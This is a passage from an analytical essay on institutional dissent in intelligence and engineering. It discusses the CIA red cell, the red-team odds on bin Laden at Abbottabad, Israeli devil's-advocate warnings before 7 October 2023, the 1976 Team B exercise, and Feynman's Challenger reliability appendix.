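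No record of a decision by Colby has come to light. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* concludes that the effort produced neither an office nor a directive. Colby may have let the officers apply the milder parts informally. The idea kept coming up. A review that Shryock sent to Colby in January 1975 recommended devil's advocacy after the agencies failed to foresee the previous summer's crisis in Cyprus. A study published within the CIA in 1977 found that an advocate had been "very useful" in producing one estimate. In 1982, a panel of senior reviewers was still recommending a trial on one or two subjects.

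### The CIA Red Cell

The CIA created a standing unit only after the intelligence failure of 11 September 2001. Within days of the attacks, the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, had the agency's head of analysis set up a "red cell" to take a pronounced "out-of-the-box" approach and write papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". The Defense Intelligence Agency appointed its own devil's advocate. Both existed before Congress required red-team analysis by law in 2004.

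The cell's design avoided much of what managers had disliked in 1974. It was small, sat outside the offices that wrote the official assessments, and took up selected questions. Its members did not have to attack a colleague's draft, and policymakers who read its papers did not have to decide whether the CIA believed them. Marchio thinks the cell grew partly out of those earlier arguments and Israel's experience, which the CIA's in-house journal had described in winter 1985.

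Most of the cell's papers remain secret. In August 2010 WikiLeaks published one from February of that year, in which the cell asked what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". The cell cited Americans who had gone abroad to plan or support attacks, and suggested that other governments might become less willing to cooperate with Washington on detaining and transferring suspects. Readers could learn from the paper even if they didn't think this outcome was likely.

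The freedom to speculate makes the cell's effect hard to measure. Marchio calls the cell a success, and it has lasted longer than Colby's proposal, but little public evidence connects any of its papers to a changed estimate or decision. A "what if" paper cannot later prove right or wrong as the Army's missile figures could. Readers can also set it aside without responding to it.

### The odds at Abbottabad

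Reviewers are harder to dismiss when they give a numerical estimate. In the spring of 2011 the CIA believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It had followed his courier there and had seen a man who paced the yard but never left the compound, but it had no photograph of the man's face. Before President Obama decided what to do, the National Counterterrorism Center, led by Michael Leiter, had a separate red team review the case.

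Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, two scholars of decision-making, wrote in 2015 that estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. Obama gives ranges for the two teams in his 2020 memoir, *A Promised Land*, and Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, has given his own figure.

| Who estimated | Chance that bin Laden was there |
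|---|---|
| Lowest individual estimates | 30–40% |
| Red team | 40–60% |
| Morell | 60% |
| CIA team | 60–80% |
| Highest individual estimate | 95% |

The red team had found no new facts about the house, but it added evidence of how much the answer depended on who was reading the file. Morell also attributed the differences in confidence to the analysts' experience. He said that those who had spent recent years successfully disrupting terrorist plots were confident, while those who had lived through the error about Iraq's weapons were more cautious. This explanation is useful, but a president cannot tell from it which group has drawn the right lesson.

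Obama listened for a few minutes to a discussion of why the teams differed, then said it was a fifty-fifty call and moved on. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that a range of estimates can always be reduced to a single figure, and that 50% was not the obvious one. The midpoint of the red team's range was 50% and the midpoint of the CIA's was 70%, so weighting them equally gives 60%. By choosing 50%, Obama in effect gave the CIA's midpoint no weight.

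Whether the disagreement over the odds mattered depends on how sure Obama needed to be that bin Laden was in the compound. If he would have sent troops at any probability above 45%, then estimates of 50%, 60% and 70% would all have led to the same order, and arguing over the difference would have wasted his time. If he had needed 65%, he would have ordered the raid on the CIA's midpoint estimate but not on the red team's. Since he ordered it at what he took to be even odds, his threshold was no higher than 50%, and only the lowest estimates could have changed his mind. The doubt was still relevant to the choice of method, because bombing the compound might have left nobody certain who had been inside, whereas soldiers could identify bin Laden.

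US forces found and killed bin Laden there on 2 May. Something with even odds happens half the time, so this one outcome does not show that the analyst who put the odds at 95% had judged the evidence better than the red team.

### The warnings of September 2023

In the autumn of 2023, the Israeli office faced the kind of case it had been founded for. Israeli officials widely believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. On 7 October, Hamas fighters broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

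The head of the review office had challenged that belief four times in the preceding weeks, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a Channel 12 report. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September, made the same case on the 26th at military intelligence's annual assessment session, and repeated it the next day at a weekly debate before the intelligence chief. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because it saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving toward normal relations and its rival, the Palestinian Authority, recovering. He wrote that both papers went to decision-makers throughout the military and political leadership.

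The account rests on a letter he wrote on 3 December, almost two months after the attack, but he was describing papers and meetings that many people could have checked. He was right about Hamas's intentions when the prevailing assessment was wrong. Still, he predicted only a "confrontation", which could mean rocket fire or another round of limited fighting, and the passages Channel 12 quoted gave no date and did not mention a mass invasion. A commander who believed every word might have reinforced missile defences but not the border fence.

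Other parts of the army had the missing detail. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence service, had obtained Hamas's plan for such an invasion, code-named "Jericho Wall" by the Israelis, more than a year before the attack, and an intelligence report on it followed in 2022. Yet nobody briefed Major General Shlomi Binder, then head of the operations division, on the plan, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that many junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm. The army had both the strategic argument about why Hamas might fight and the evidence of how it would do so, but nobody with authority put them together. If Aman had given the plan to the review office and asked what would have to be true for Hamas to carry it out, the September papers might have been harder to ignore.

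Both papers were easy to ignore. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that the office had shrunk to a handful of staff and that senior officials disregarded both papers. The office's routine may also have made its warnings easier to dismiss. An office that must write about unlikely disasters issues many warnings that come to nothing, so its readers learn to treat the next one as part of the procedure, even when the author means it, as he evidently did here. His readers could disagree without having to say why or name the evidence that would change their minds.

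Officers held to the same assumption despite far more specific evidence. *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (Hoover Institution, 2025) records that the army published the findings of its internal inquiry in February 2025. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs on the evening and night before the attack, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, and officers explained them away. A paper about Saudi diplomacy was unlikely to persuade officers who dismissed those signs within hours of the assault.

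Some insiders doubt that the attitude has changed. Dozens of military intelligence reservists, including lieutenant colonels, told the State Comptroller that their directorate, Aman, still clings to outdated concepts and stifles dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*. They were supposedly free to disagree under Aman's old slogan, "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action".

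Better procedures within Aman would not have applied to the politicians who also received its assessments. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that psychological and organisational accounts of the surprise leave out politicians, whose worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge a warning, discount it or ignore it. This argument applies to the September papers, which went to politicians as well as generals. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, information about Hamas's plan first came to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention in 2018. The army later asked an outside panel under a retired general, Roni Numa, to examine how it had handled the plan, but the panel's mandate covers only military officials.

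## Team B and the 1976 estimate of Soviet forces

Every year in the 1970s, the Director of Central Intelligence gave the president an estimate, numbered NIE 11-3/8, of the Soviet forces that could attack the United States. The estimate mattered to weapons budgets and to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the two countries negotiated limits on missiles and bombers. In 1976 the intelligence agencies agreed to let outside critics study the same secret evidence and write a rival report. The official analysts became known as Team A and the critics as Team B. The exercise is still the best-known American trial of competitive analysis.

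The critics could point to a real error. After overestimating Soviet missiles in the missile-gap years, the agencies underestimated them for much of the 1960s. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He took the forecasts from the defence secretaries' annual statements, which relied on the estimates. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) reports that the low figure in the range never exceeded the real number, the middle figure did so twice and the high figure nine times. If the forecasters had leaned neither way, the middle figure should have been too high about as often as it was too low.

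### From the first request to Bush's consent

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens and former officials who reviewed the agencies' work, took up the criticism. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller and John Foster, a former Pentagon official. In June 1975 the board produced an "Alternative NIE", which warned that American land-based missiles, submarines and bombers might all lose their credibility as a deterrent by 1977.

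On 8 August the board's chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter, according to the notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. The board thought the latest estimate underrated Soviet missile accuracy, antisubmarine warfare and low-altitude air defence, and was too confident given the gaps in the evidence. The board asked Ford to order a competing assessment.

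After the 1973 war, William Colby had looked for a way to challenge consensus from within the agencies, but he did not want outsiders writing a rival estimate. With the agency heads' unanimous support, he suggested that the board first examine the estimate then being prepared. He told Ford in November that he found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could be more thorough than the agencies. Howard Stoertz, who supervised the Soviet estimates, feared that a parallel paper would put undue pressure on the analysts. Ford shelved the idea. In a letter to Anderson on 2 December, Colby still praised the board's complaint as a fine example of independent assessment (CIA 1975).

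The delay gave the board better evidence. Three current and former intelligence officers reviewed ten years of strategic estimates and reported in February 1976. They found that the agencies had usually identified new weapons soon after testing began, had been right about Soviet difficulties in hunting submarines, and had overestimated how fast Moscow would deploy missile defences. But the estimates of the middle and late 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviet Union was to build a large missile force. Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, thought this failure made it hard to argue against doing something.

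In April three board members, Teller, Foster and the businessman Robert Galvin, asked again. George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby by then. Bush's deputy George Carver, who had ridiculed devil's advocacy two years earlier, warned him that hardliners on the board wanted intelligence officers to emphasise the worst things the Soviet Union could do, so that the government would respond. Carver still negotiated the terms with Galvin and drafted a letter for the board to sign. On 26 May Bush wrote on Carver's covering note, "Let her fly!! OK." By June the two sides had agreed the ground rules.

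Ronald Reagan was then challenging Ford for the Republican nomination by attacking détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. In March Ford announced that he would stop using the word. In mid-May Reagan led him by 468 committed delegates to 318. Rovner argues that the White House let the board have its way to placate the Republican right, and calls the result politicisation.

The timing supports Rovner, but the evidence is circumstantial. He concedes that Bush's reasons are unclear and that his own theory, in which leaders press intelligence agencies to support their policies, does not fully explain why a president would allow an attack on his own. William Hyland, the deputy national security adviser, had thought the exercise would relieve pressure on the CIA, and later called it "a case of self-inflicted damage". The primaries may explain why the government gave in to the board's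 request, but they cannot explain the request itself, which the board made months before Reagan became a serious threat.

### Two technical panels and one on Soviet aims

There were three B teams. One studied Soviet low-altitude air defence, another the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the third what Soviet leaders wanted their forces for. Bush's representatives ran the exercise, but members of the board helped choose the participants, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

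Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives, and the name Team B usually refers to his group alone. Its other members were the strategist William Van Cleave, the Soviet specialist Thomas Wolfe, and two retired generals, John Vogt and Daniel Graham. Graham had run the staff that drew up Colby's proposals for devil's advocates. The five advisers included Paul Nitze, who had served in several administrations, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

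Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges in its introduction that the organisers deliberately selected members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to decide whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. Nobody commissioned a panel to see whether the same evidence supported a good case for more modest aims.

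Pipes's group had access to the data behind the estimate and about twelve weeks to read it and write a report. Its members thought this was too little time. They heard briefings from serving officials and from Sherman Kent, the former head of the estimates office. George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was one of the briefers and had already told the board that the estimates were too mild, as had Graham while at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Some of the insiders who had lost the agencies' internal quarrel were now advising or writing the rival report, so the panel was less independent of that quarrel than its outside status suggested.

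The agencies had begun their annual estimate before the B teams existed, and it covered far more than the three disputed questions. The two sides drafted separately, with occasional contact. They met formally three times, after the B teams had finished their first drafts. The CIA and its partners sent relatively junior specialists to face well-known and articulate opponents. These specialists disagreed among themselves, although they all had the role of doves in the exercise.

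Roland Herbst explained the accuracy panel's reasoning at a joint meeting on 9 September, according to minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). A missile's design does not reveal how accurately it will land, because accuracy depends on the quality of its guidance instruments. His panel thought Soviet instruments were better than the agencies believed, but admitted that it had no data on the guidance systems in two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The air-defence panel believed that Soviet defences might let through only 10 to 15% of an attacking American bomber force. It also reported that cruise missiles would be an effective counter, and that there was more data than anyone could evaluate in the time available.

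The Senate committee found real give-and-take in these technical discussions and judged that both panels had contributed constructively. The two sides could narrow a disagreement about guidance instruments by asking what each assumed about a component and what test data would change the answer. This was much harder on Soviet objectives, because the two sides disagreed about what counted as evidence.

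The Pipes panel had also decided at its first meeting, on 18 August, that its product would be a "lawyer's brief". A week later Pipes said that if the members reached a different view of the threat, they should make the strongest case they could for it. A one-sided case can be useful if the reader also has the opposing case and a way to judge between them. But the estimate was not written as a reply to Team B, and the committee thought the estimate's passage on Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful.

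### How Pipes reached his conclusion

Pipes and his colleagues began by noting that the agencies' satellites and listening posts provided a great deal of information about weapons but very little about motives. Analysts could count missile silos, but to interpret the count they had to assume something about why Soviet leaders wanted them. If they did not state and test that assumption, they would probably use one drawn from their own society.

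The panel accused the drafters of mirror-imaging, or projecting American attitudes onto Soviet leaders, and thought this perhaps the gravest flaw in the estimates. It argued that Americans came from a commercial, democratic country long safe from invasion, and saw war as an aberration and military spending as a burden. American strategists also largely accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side can rationally start a nuclear war if both can destroy the other in reply. In the panel's view, the drafters therefore expected Soviet leaders to want a secure deterrent, to stop building once they had matched the United States, and to spend the savings on consumers.

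The panel disagreed, based on its own reading of Soviet history, military writing and conduct. In its view, Soviet theorists treated war as an instrument of politics, and Soviet leaders judged their opportunities by the "correlation of forces", a balance that included economic strength and morale as well as weapons. The panel pointed to more than 700 structures that the Soviet Union had hardened against nuclear attack, and to its plans for sheltering and evacuating civilians. It argued that a government content with deterrence would not take such precautions. It concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and might believe that they could soon fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

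The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Showing that analysts had attributed American motives to the Soviets does not establish what the Soviets' motives were. Some of the physical evidence also fitted either theory, since a country that wants only to retaliate still needs command posts that can survive a first strike.

The panel also framed its thesis so that little evidence could count against it. It granted that Soviet leaders had usually been cautious and had backed down in confrontations with the United States, but attributed their caution to military weakness and expected it to disappear as they grew stronger. Both bold behaviour and continued caution would therefore fit the theory, since caution could be taken to mean that the military balance had not yet shifted far enough.

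*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft CIA review by the intelligence community's own staff, was similarly divided. The reviewers complained that Team B's view was "asserted, not documented", but after rereading the estimates since 1960, they largely upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. The agencies had expected Moscow to settle for parity, although Soviet writings available at the time showed that its military had considered assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. Analysts might have expected Moscow to want superiority if they had paid more attention to the Soviet rocket forces' origin in the artillery, where more guns are always better.

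The reviewers rejected Team B's suggestion that drafters had played down the threat to protect détente and SALT. They said the low missile forecasts of the 1960s had been based on reasons that seemed sound at the time, such as the age of the missiles being deployed and the demands of other programmes. They attributed the increasingly pessimistic estimates of the 1970s to constant reappraisal of the evidence. Because the reviewers belonged to the organisation Team B was criticising, their concessions carry more weight than their defence of the estimates.

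In a memorandum responding to the draft, one official wrote that he would have signed Team B's report. He said he had written most of the Air Force footnotes that Team B praised. He admitted that the report lacked documentation, which he blamed on a shortage of time (CIA 1977).

### The claims against later evidence

Some of Team B's claims were specific enough to check. The agencies revised their figures in the 1980s, and visitors and interviewers learned more as the Soviet Union opened up.

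| Subject | Official view, 1975–76 | B teams, 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Mainly for use against Europe and China | Able to reach the United States; perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | About 235 in 1984 |
| Search for American missile submarines | Little potential for success within ten years | New detectors perhaps already in service | Some wake sensors, but no known ability to search the open ocean |
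| Laser and beam weapons | Limited prospects against missiles | An effort "difficult to overestimate" | Test lasers far too weak to be weapons |
| Missile accuracy | A growing threat to American silos by the early 1980s | Better guidance than the agencies thought | Agencies reduced the SS-19's rated accuracy in 1985 |
| Military spending | CIA doubled its figure in May 1976 | No serious competition from civilian needs | Growth of about 2% a year after 1976 |

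The dispute over the Backfire was partly about its range. Most agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles and return without refuelling, while a new CIA study put the distance at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B replied that the number hardly mattered, because every Backfire analysts had seen carried a refuelling probe. With two in-flight refuellings, even the least capable version could attack the United States. But Team B also listed the contrary evidence: few tankers, little refuelling practice, short training flights and no use of Arctic bases.

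That evidence was the better guide to how the Soviet Union would use the aircraft. The Soviet Union never built enough tankers to send Backfires across the Arctic in large numbers. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, promised to build no more than 30 Backfires a year. At that rate, the twenty or so that Team B counted in 1976 would have grown to roughly 230 by early 1984, close to the 235 that the historian Anne Hessing Cahn later reported. Soviet and Russian factories took until the early 1990s to build about 500.

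Team B had better grounds for criticising what the official estimate said about detecting submarines. The estimate was unusually confident about what Soviet researchers would not achieve in ten years, even though American analysts knew little about some of the technologies. But the panel then reasoned that because the Soviet Union had spent so much on research, the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand", and might mean that it had already deployed one. The panel was treating the failure to find a system as evidence for its existence, as the Air Force had done with unsuccessful searches for missile sites in 1961. Soviet engineers did fit some attack submarines with sensors that could detect another vessel's wake, but in their estimates in the 1980s American analysts still doubted that the Soviet navy could find missile submarines in the open ocean.

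The evidence on lasers came later, in July 1989, when a party of American congressmen and scientists visited Sary Shagan. The Pentagon had portrayed this test site as the home of a laser weapon, but the visitors found equipment far too weak for the purpose. The agencies' 1985 revision of their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy made the earlier alarm about missile accuracy look excessive. The technical panel had argued well and found a receptive audience, but a good discussion could still move an estimate in the wrong direction.

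Team B seemed to have its best new evidence on military spending. Until 1975 the agencies thought the Soviet Union spent 6 to 8% of its national product on defence. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 then reported a figure twice as large as the American estimate, and the CIA doubled its estimate. Team B took this as proof that the Soviet Union gave military needs priority in allocating resources and that the civilian economy did not limit its strategic forces.

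The doubling meant that the same tanks and missiles had cost more than analysts thought, not that there were twice as many. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told Ford on 18 May that the agencies had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that Soviet military strength was unchanged. The higher cost was some evidence of Soviet determination, as Team B argued, but it was equally evidence of a wasteful economy. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed to about 2% a year since 1976, and that purchases of weapons had hardly grown. The slowdown began in about the year Team B wrote its report, which had found no constraint on Soviet military spending.

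Team B was more accurate about Soviet doctrine than about Soviet intentions. In 1995 John Hines and colleagues completed a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. The study found that the General Staff had planned to fight a nuclear war if one came, and had not embraced the American theory of stable mutual vulnerability. But Soviet leaders feared such a war and wanted to avoid it, and the study concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. Defenders of Team B can cite the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as evidence of the growing boldness the team predicted, but Moscow did not use its supposed advantage to force a confrontation with NATO in the early 1980s.

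The official estimates did poorly too, but their errors changed direction. In 1964 the agencies badly misjudged Moscow, seeing no reason to believe that it wanted to match the American missile force. By 1975 they were openly asking whether it wanted superiority. A CIA review in 1989 found that the estimates written from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Team B was therefore pushing the estimates upward when they were already starting to run too high. Wohlstetter's figures, which described the forecasters of the 1960s, were a poor guide to the forecasters of 1976.

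### The leaks and the finished estimate

News of the exercise reached the press in October 1976, while the teams were still at work. On 2 December Pipes and his colleagues discussed how to get their report to a wider audience. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, had refused to declassify it. Pipes considered publishing articles without the classified facts, or using the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz worried that opponents would leak selected passages to discredit the report.

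On 26 December the *New York Times* reported that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee called this incorrect and said that leaks had put secret questions before the public in garbled and one-sided form. Both Bush and Leo Cherne, the board's new chairman, had forbidden leaks. Investigators never established who was responsible. The minutes show that Team B's members wanted publicity, but do not show that any of them leaked.

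The estimate had changed, though less than the newspaper claimed. The 1975 edition, written before the panels met, had already raised the "elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted superiority. The 1976 edition acknowledged that Soviet planners thought about winning a war, but according to Senator Malcolm Wallop it still measured the two sides' forces by the standards of assured destruction. The 1976 edition was also more explicit about its comparisons of American and Soviet strength, which Team B had attacked as unsupported guesses. The staff review found that the 1976 estimates did a reasonable job of stating the basis for these comparisons, and the director promised the board that future estimates would label them.

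Team B's influence is hard to separate from that of the dissenters inside the agencies and the continuing Soviet build-up. The National Institute for Public Policy, which supports the Team B report's argument, credited it in an introduction to a 2025 reprint with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. The staff reviewers had described a slow change that was already under way. Team B's proposals to put the estimates under an official reporting directly to the president, and to appoint a new outside team perhaps every second year, made no progress at first. President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977.

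The panel's ideas had more success in politics. In November 1976 Nitze and others launched the Committee on the Present Danger, which warned of Soviet superiority and campaigned against the SALT II treaty. Pipes and Van Cleave were also members. In early 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Reagan brought Pipes onto his National Security Council staff in 1981 and greatly increased military spending. But Reagan had been making the same argument in the primaries before Team B first met, so the panel lent authority to an existing campaign.

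### The Senate's quarrel over membership

In February 1978 the Senate committee published a summary of its findings. It considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and said the agencies should make more use of outside experts. But it found that the composition of the Pipes panel had predetermined the outcome. The panel had also spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the board and the director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion and that whoever appointed them supervise them more closely. It also wanted estimates to state disagreements openly, with the assumptions and evidence behind them, and to identify judgments that had changed.

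Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, thought the exercise was "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the estimates already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the official team than either the CIA or the State Department. He argued that a hawkish minority therefore did not need an outside panel to be heard. He also thought the exercise had intimidated people with more balanced views.

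The selection of the Pipes panel supports Hart's account, as does the board's long-standing belief that the estimates were too mild. The account fits the two technical panels less well, since the committee found that they had argued constructively, and it does not address the error the board had found. Hart was right that dissenting agencies could write footnotes, but those footnotes had not led the agencies to correct a decade of low forecasts.

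Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the choice of sceptics. He argued that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to appoint people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have called on analysts who had doubted the missile gap. He added that officials who disliked a panel's findings, including those whose work it had criticised, would always call it unrepresentative.

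The agencies themselves admitted that Team B found a serious weakness in their estimates, which is a good argument for using a one-sided panel to look for weaknesses. But the panel's conclusion is not good evidence about Soviet aims. If the organisers choose ten people because they think the threat is worse than the agencies say, a president learns almost nothing from their agreement that it is worse. He would learn more if people who had begun with different opinions came to agree, or if a second panel had argued that the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked. Members of a broadly chosen panel, however, may compromise on the sort of cautious text that outside review should challenge. Two opposed panels would have avoided both problems, but would have made more work for the reader.

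Wallop, a Republican, objected to the committee's decision not to judge which side was right. He argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody could assess the exercise by procedure alone. He believed that the estimates had failed for ten years and that this record warranted Team B's pointed criticism. Moynihan similarly proposed judging each side by how well it had predicted and explained events.

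In 1978 the committee could not have applied that test to most of the claims, because they concerned later years, such as the forecast of Backfire bombers for 1984. It could judge only whether the organisers had given people a fair chance to change their minds in response to the evidence. The test can now be applied, and Team B's criticism of the 1960s estimates does much better on it than its own forecasts.

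## Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report, 1986

Richard Feynman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), joined the presidential commission on the Challenger accident in February 1986. Unlike the critics picked for Team B, who already disagreed with the official estimates, he at first needed a briefing on the space shuttle. By June he had collected much of his evidence himself and disagreed with the chairman over what the commission should say. The commission dealt with engineering rather than intelligence, but its members, like those of a board of estimates, had to put their names to a single text.

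The shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan gave a thirteen-member commission, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, 120 days to find out why. According to Physics Today's *Challenger calamity*, the commission traced the immediate cause to a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas.

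### A commissioner who did his own fieldwork

Feynman (1987) described his months on the commission in a lecture that Caltech's magazine printed. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory briefed him before the first meeting, and he wrote about scorched O-rings in the second line of his notes. Rogers wanted to proceed in an orderly way and avoid leaks. Feynman, who found public hearings almost useless, arranged his own briefings at NASA and stayed behind at the Kennedy Space Center to question the people who had photographed the launch and those who had assembled the boosters.

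Another commissioner, Air Force general Donald Kutyna, prompted Feynman to ask what cold did to the seals. At a televised hearing, Feynman clamped a piece of O-ring, put it in iced water and showed that it did not spring back. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to stop the launch. In *Roger M. Boisjoly on Feynman*, he remembers many telephone calls from Feynman, although someone had told Feynman not to talk to engineers like Boisjoly.

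At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's propulsion, Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers also disagreed about the main engines. He asked three engineers and a manager to write on slips of paper, before seeing each other's answers, the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a very small amount, and put epsilon at 1 in 100,000. Kent's 1951 poll of his board had shown a similar spread.

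### What the estimates implied

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

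Feynman used a base rate, the frequency of failure in similar cases, to judge between the estimates. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. The count included early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, engineers might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle had two boosters, so the risk per flight was double each of these rates.

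If every flight has the same chance *p* of a loss, 100 flights should produce 100 × *p* losses on average. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 100 flights | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Boosters only, each failing 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 18% |
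| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Boosters only, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 | 87% |
| Boosters only, mature-rocket rate of 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | 4 | 98% |
| Boosters only, full record of 1 in 25 | about 1 in 12 | 8 | over 99.9% |

Even the booster reliability that Feynman considered out of reach implied a risk 200 times as high as management's estimate. The engineers' estimate of one failure in 100 flights was also fairly hopeful, because it required each of the two boosters to fail no more than once in 200 flights, even if nothing else ever went wrong.

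NASA officials replied that Ullian's record covered unmanned rockets, and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities, and he wondered why, in that case, management's figure differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

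The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were only slight evidence for management's estimate. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% at the engineers' figure of 1 loss in 100 flights, and almost 100% at management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The loss on the 25th flight was much stronger evidence for the engineers' estimate. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at their figure and 0.025% at management's.

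Engineers and managers were less clearly divided than the opening of the appendix suggests. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The estimate from Rocketdyne, which was selling the engines, was closer in proportion to that of NASA's managers than to that of Marshall's engineers. In his lecture, Feynman remembered the Marshall figure as 1 in 200.

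Ullian had heard management's estimate of the risk before the accident, when he had to decide whether the boosters should carry explosive charges so that ground staff could destroy a shuttle falling toward a city. Senior officials told him the shuttle was too safe to need them.

### The safety factor of three

Before Challenger's last launch, officials had to decide whether O-ring erosion on earlier flights made the launch unsafe. They noted that hot gas on a previous flight had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and that in a test a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. They concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

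Feynman objected that engineers use the term for a design's capacity to bear more than its expected load without damage. A bridge designed to hold three times its expected load has a safety factor of three, which allows for flawed steel or an unusually heavy lorry. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and there was no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode. Since nobody fully understood why they did, or why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

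Officials had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice the curve's value and others half, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. With that scatter alone, the burn could have reached two-thirds of the radius instead of one-third.

NASA's managers made the reverse of the Air Force's mistake about missile sites. When damage did not destroy a shuttle, they took that as a sign that the damage was safe. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

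### Cracked blades and tested software

To find out whether the boosters were an exception, Feynman examined two other systems. The main engines had a better thrust-to-weight ratio than any before them, but NASA had designed and assembled them all at once, without first testing each material and component thoroughly. Faults were therefore expensive to trace and correct. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine runs for 500 seconds a mission, so this works out to at least one surprise in every 500 engine-missions, not counting the problems engineers already knew about.

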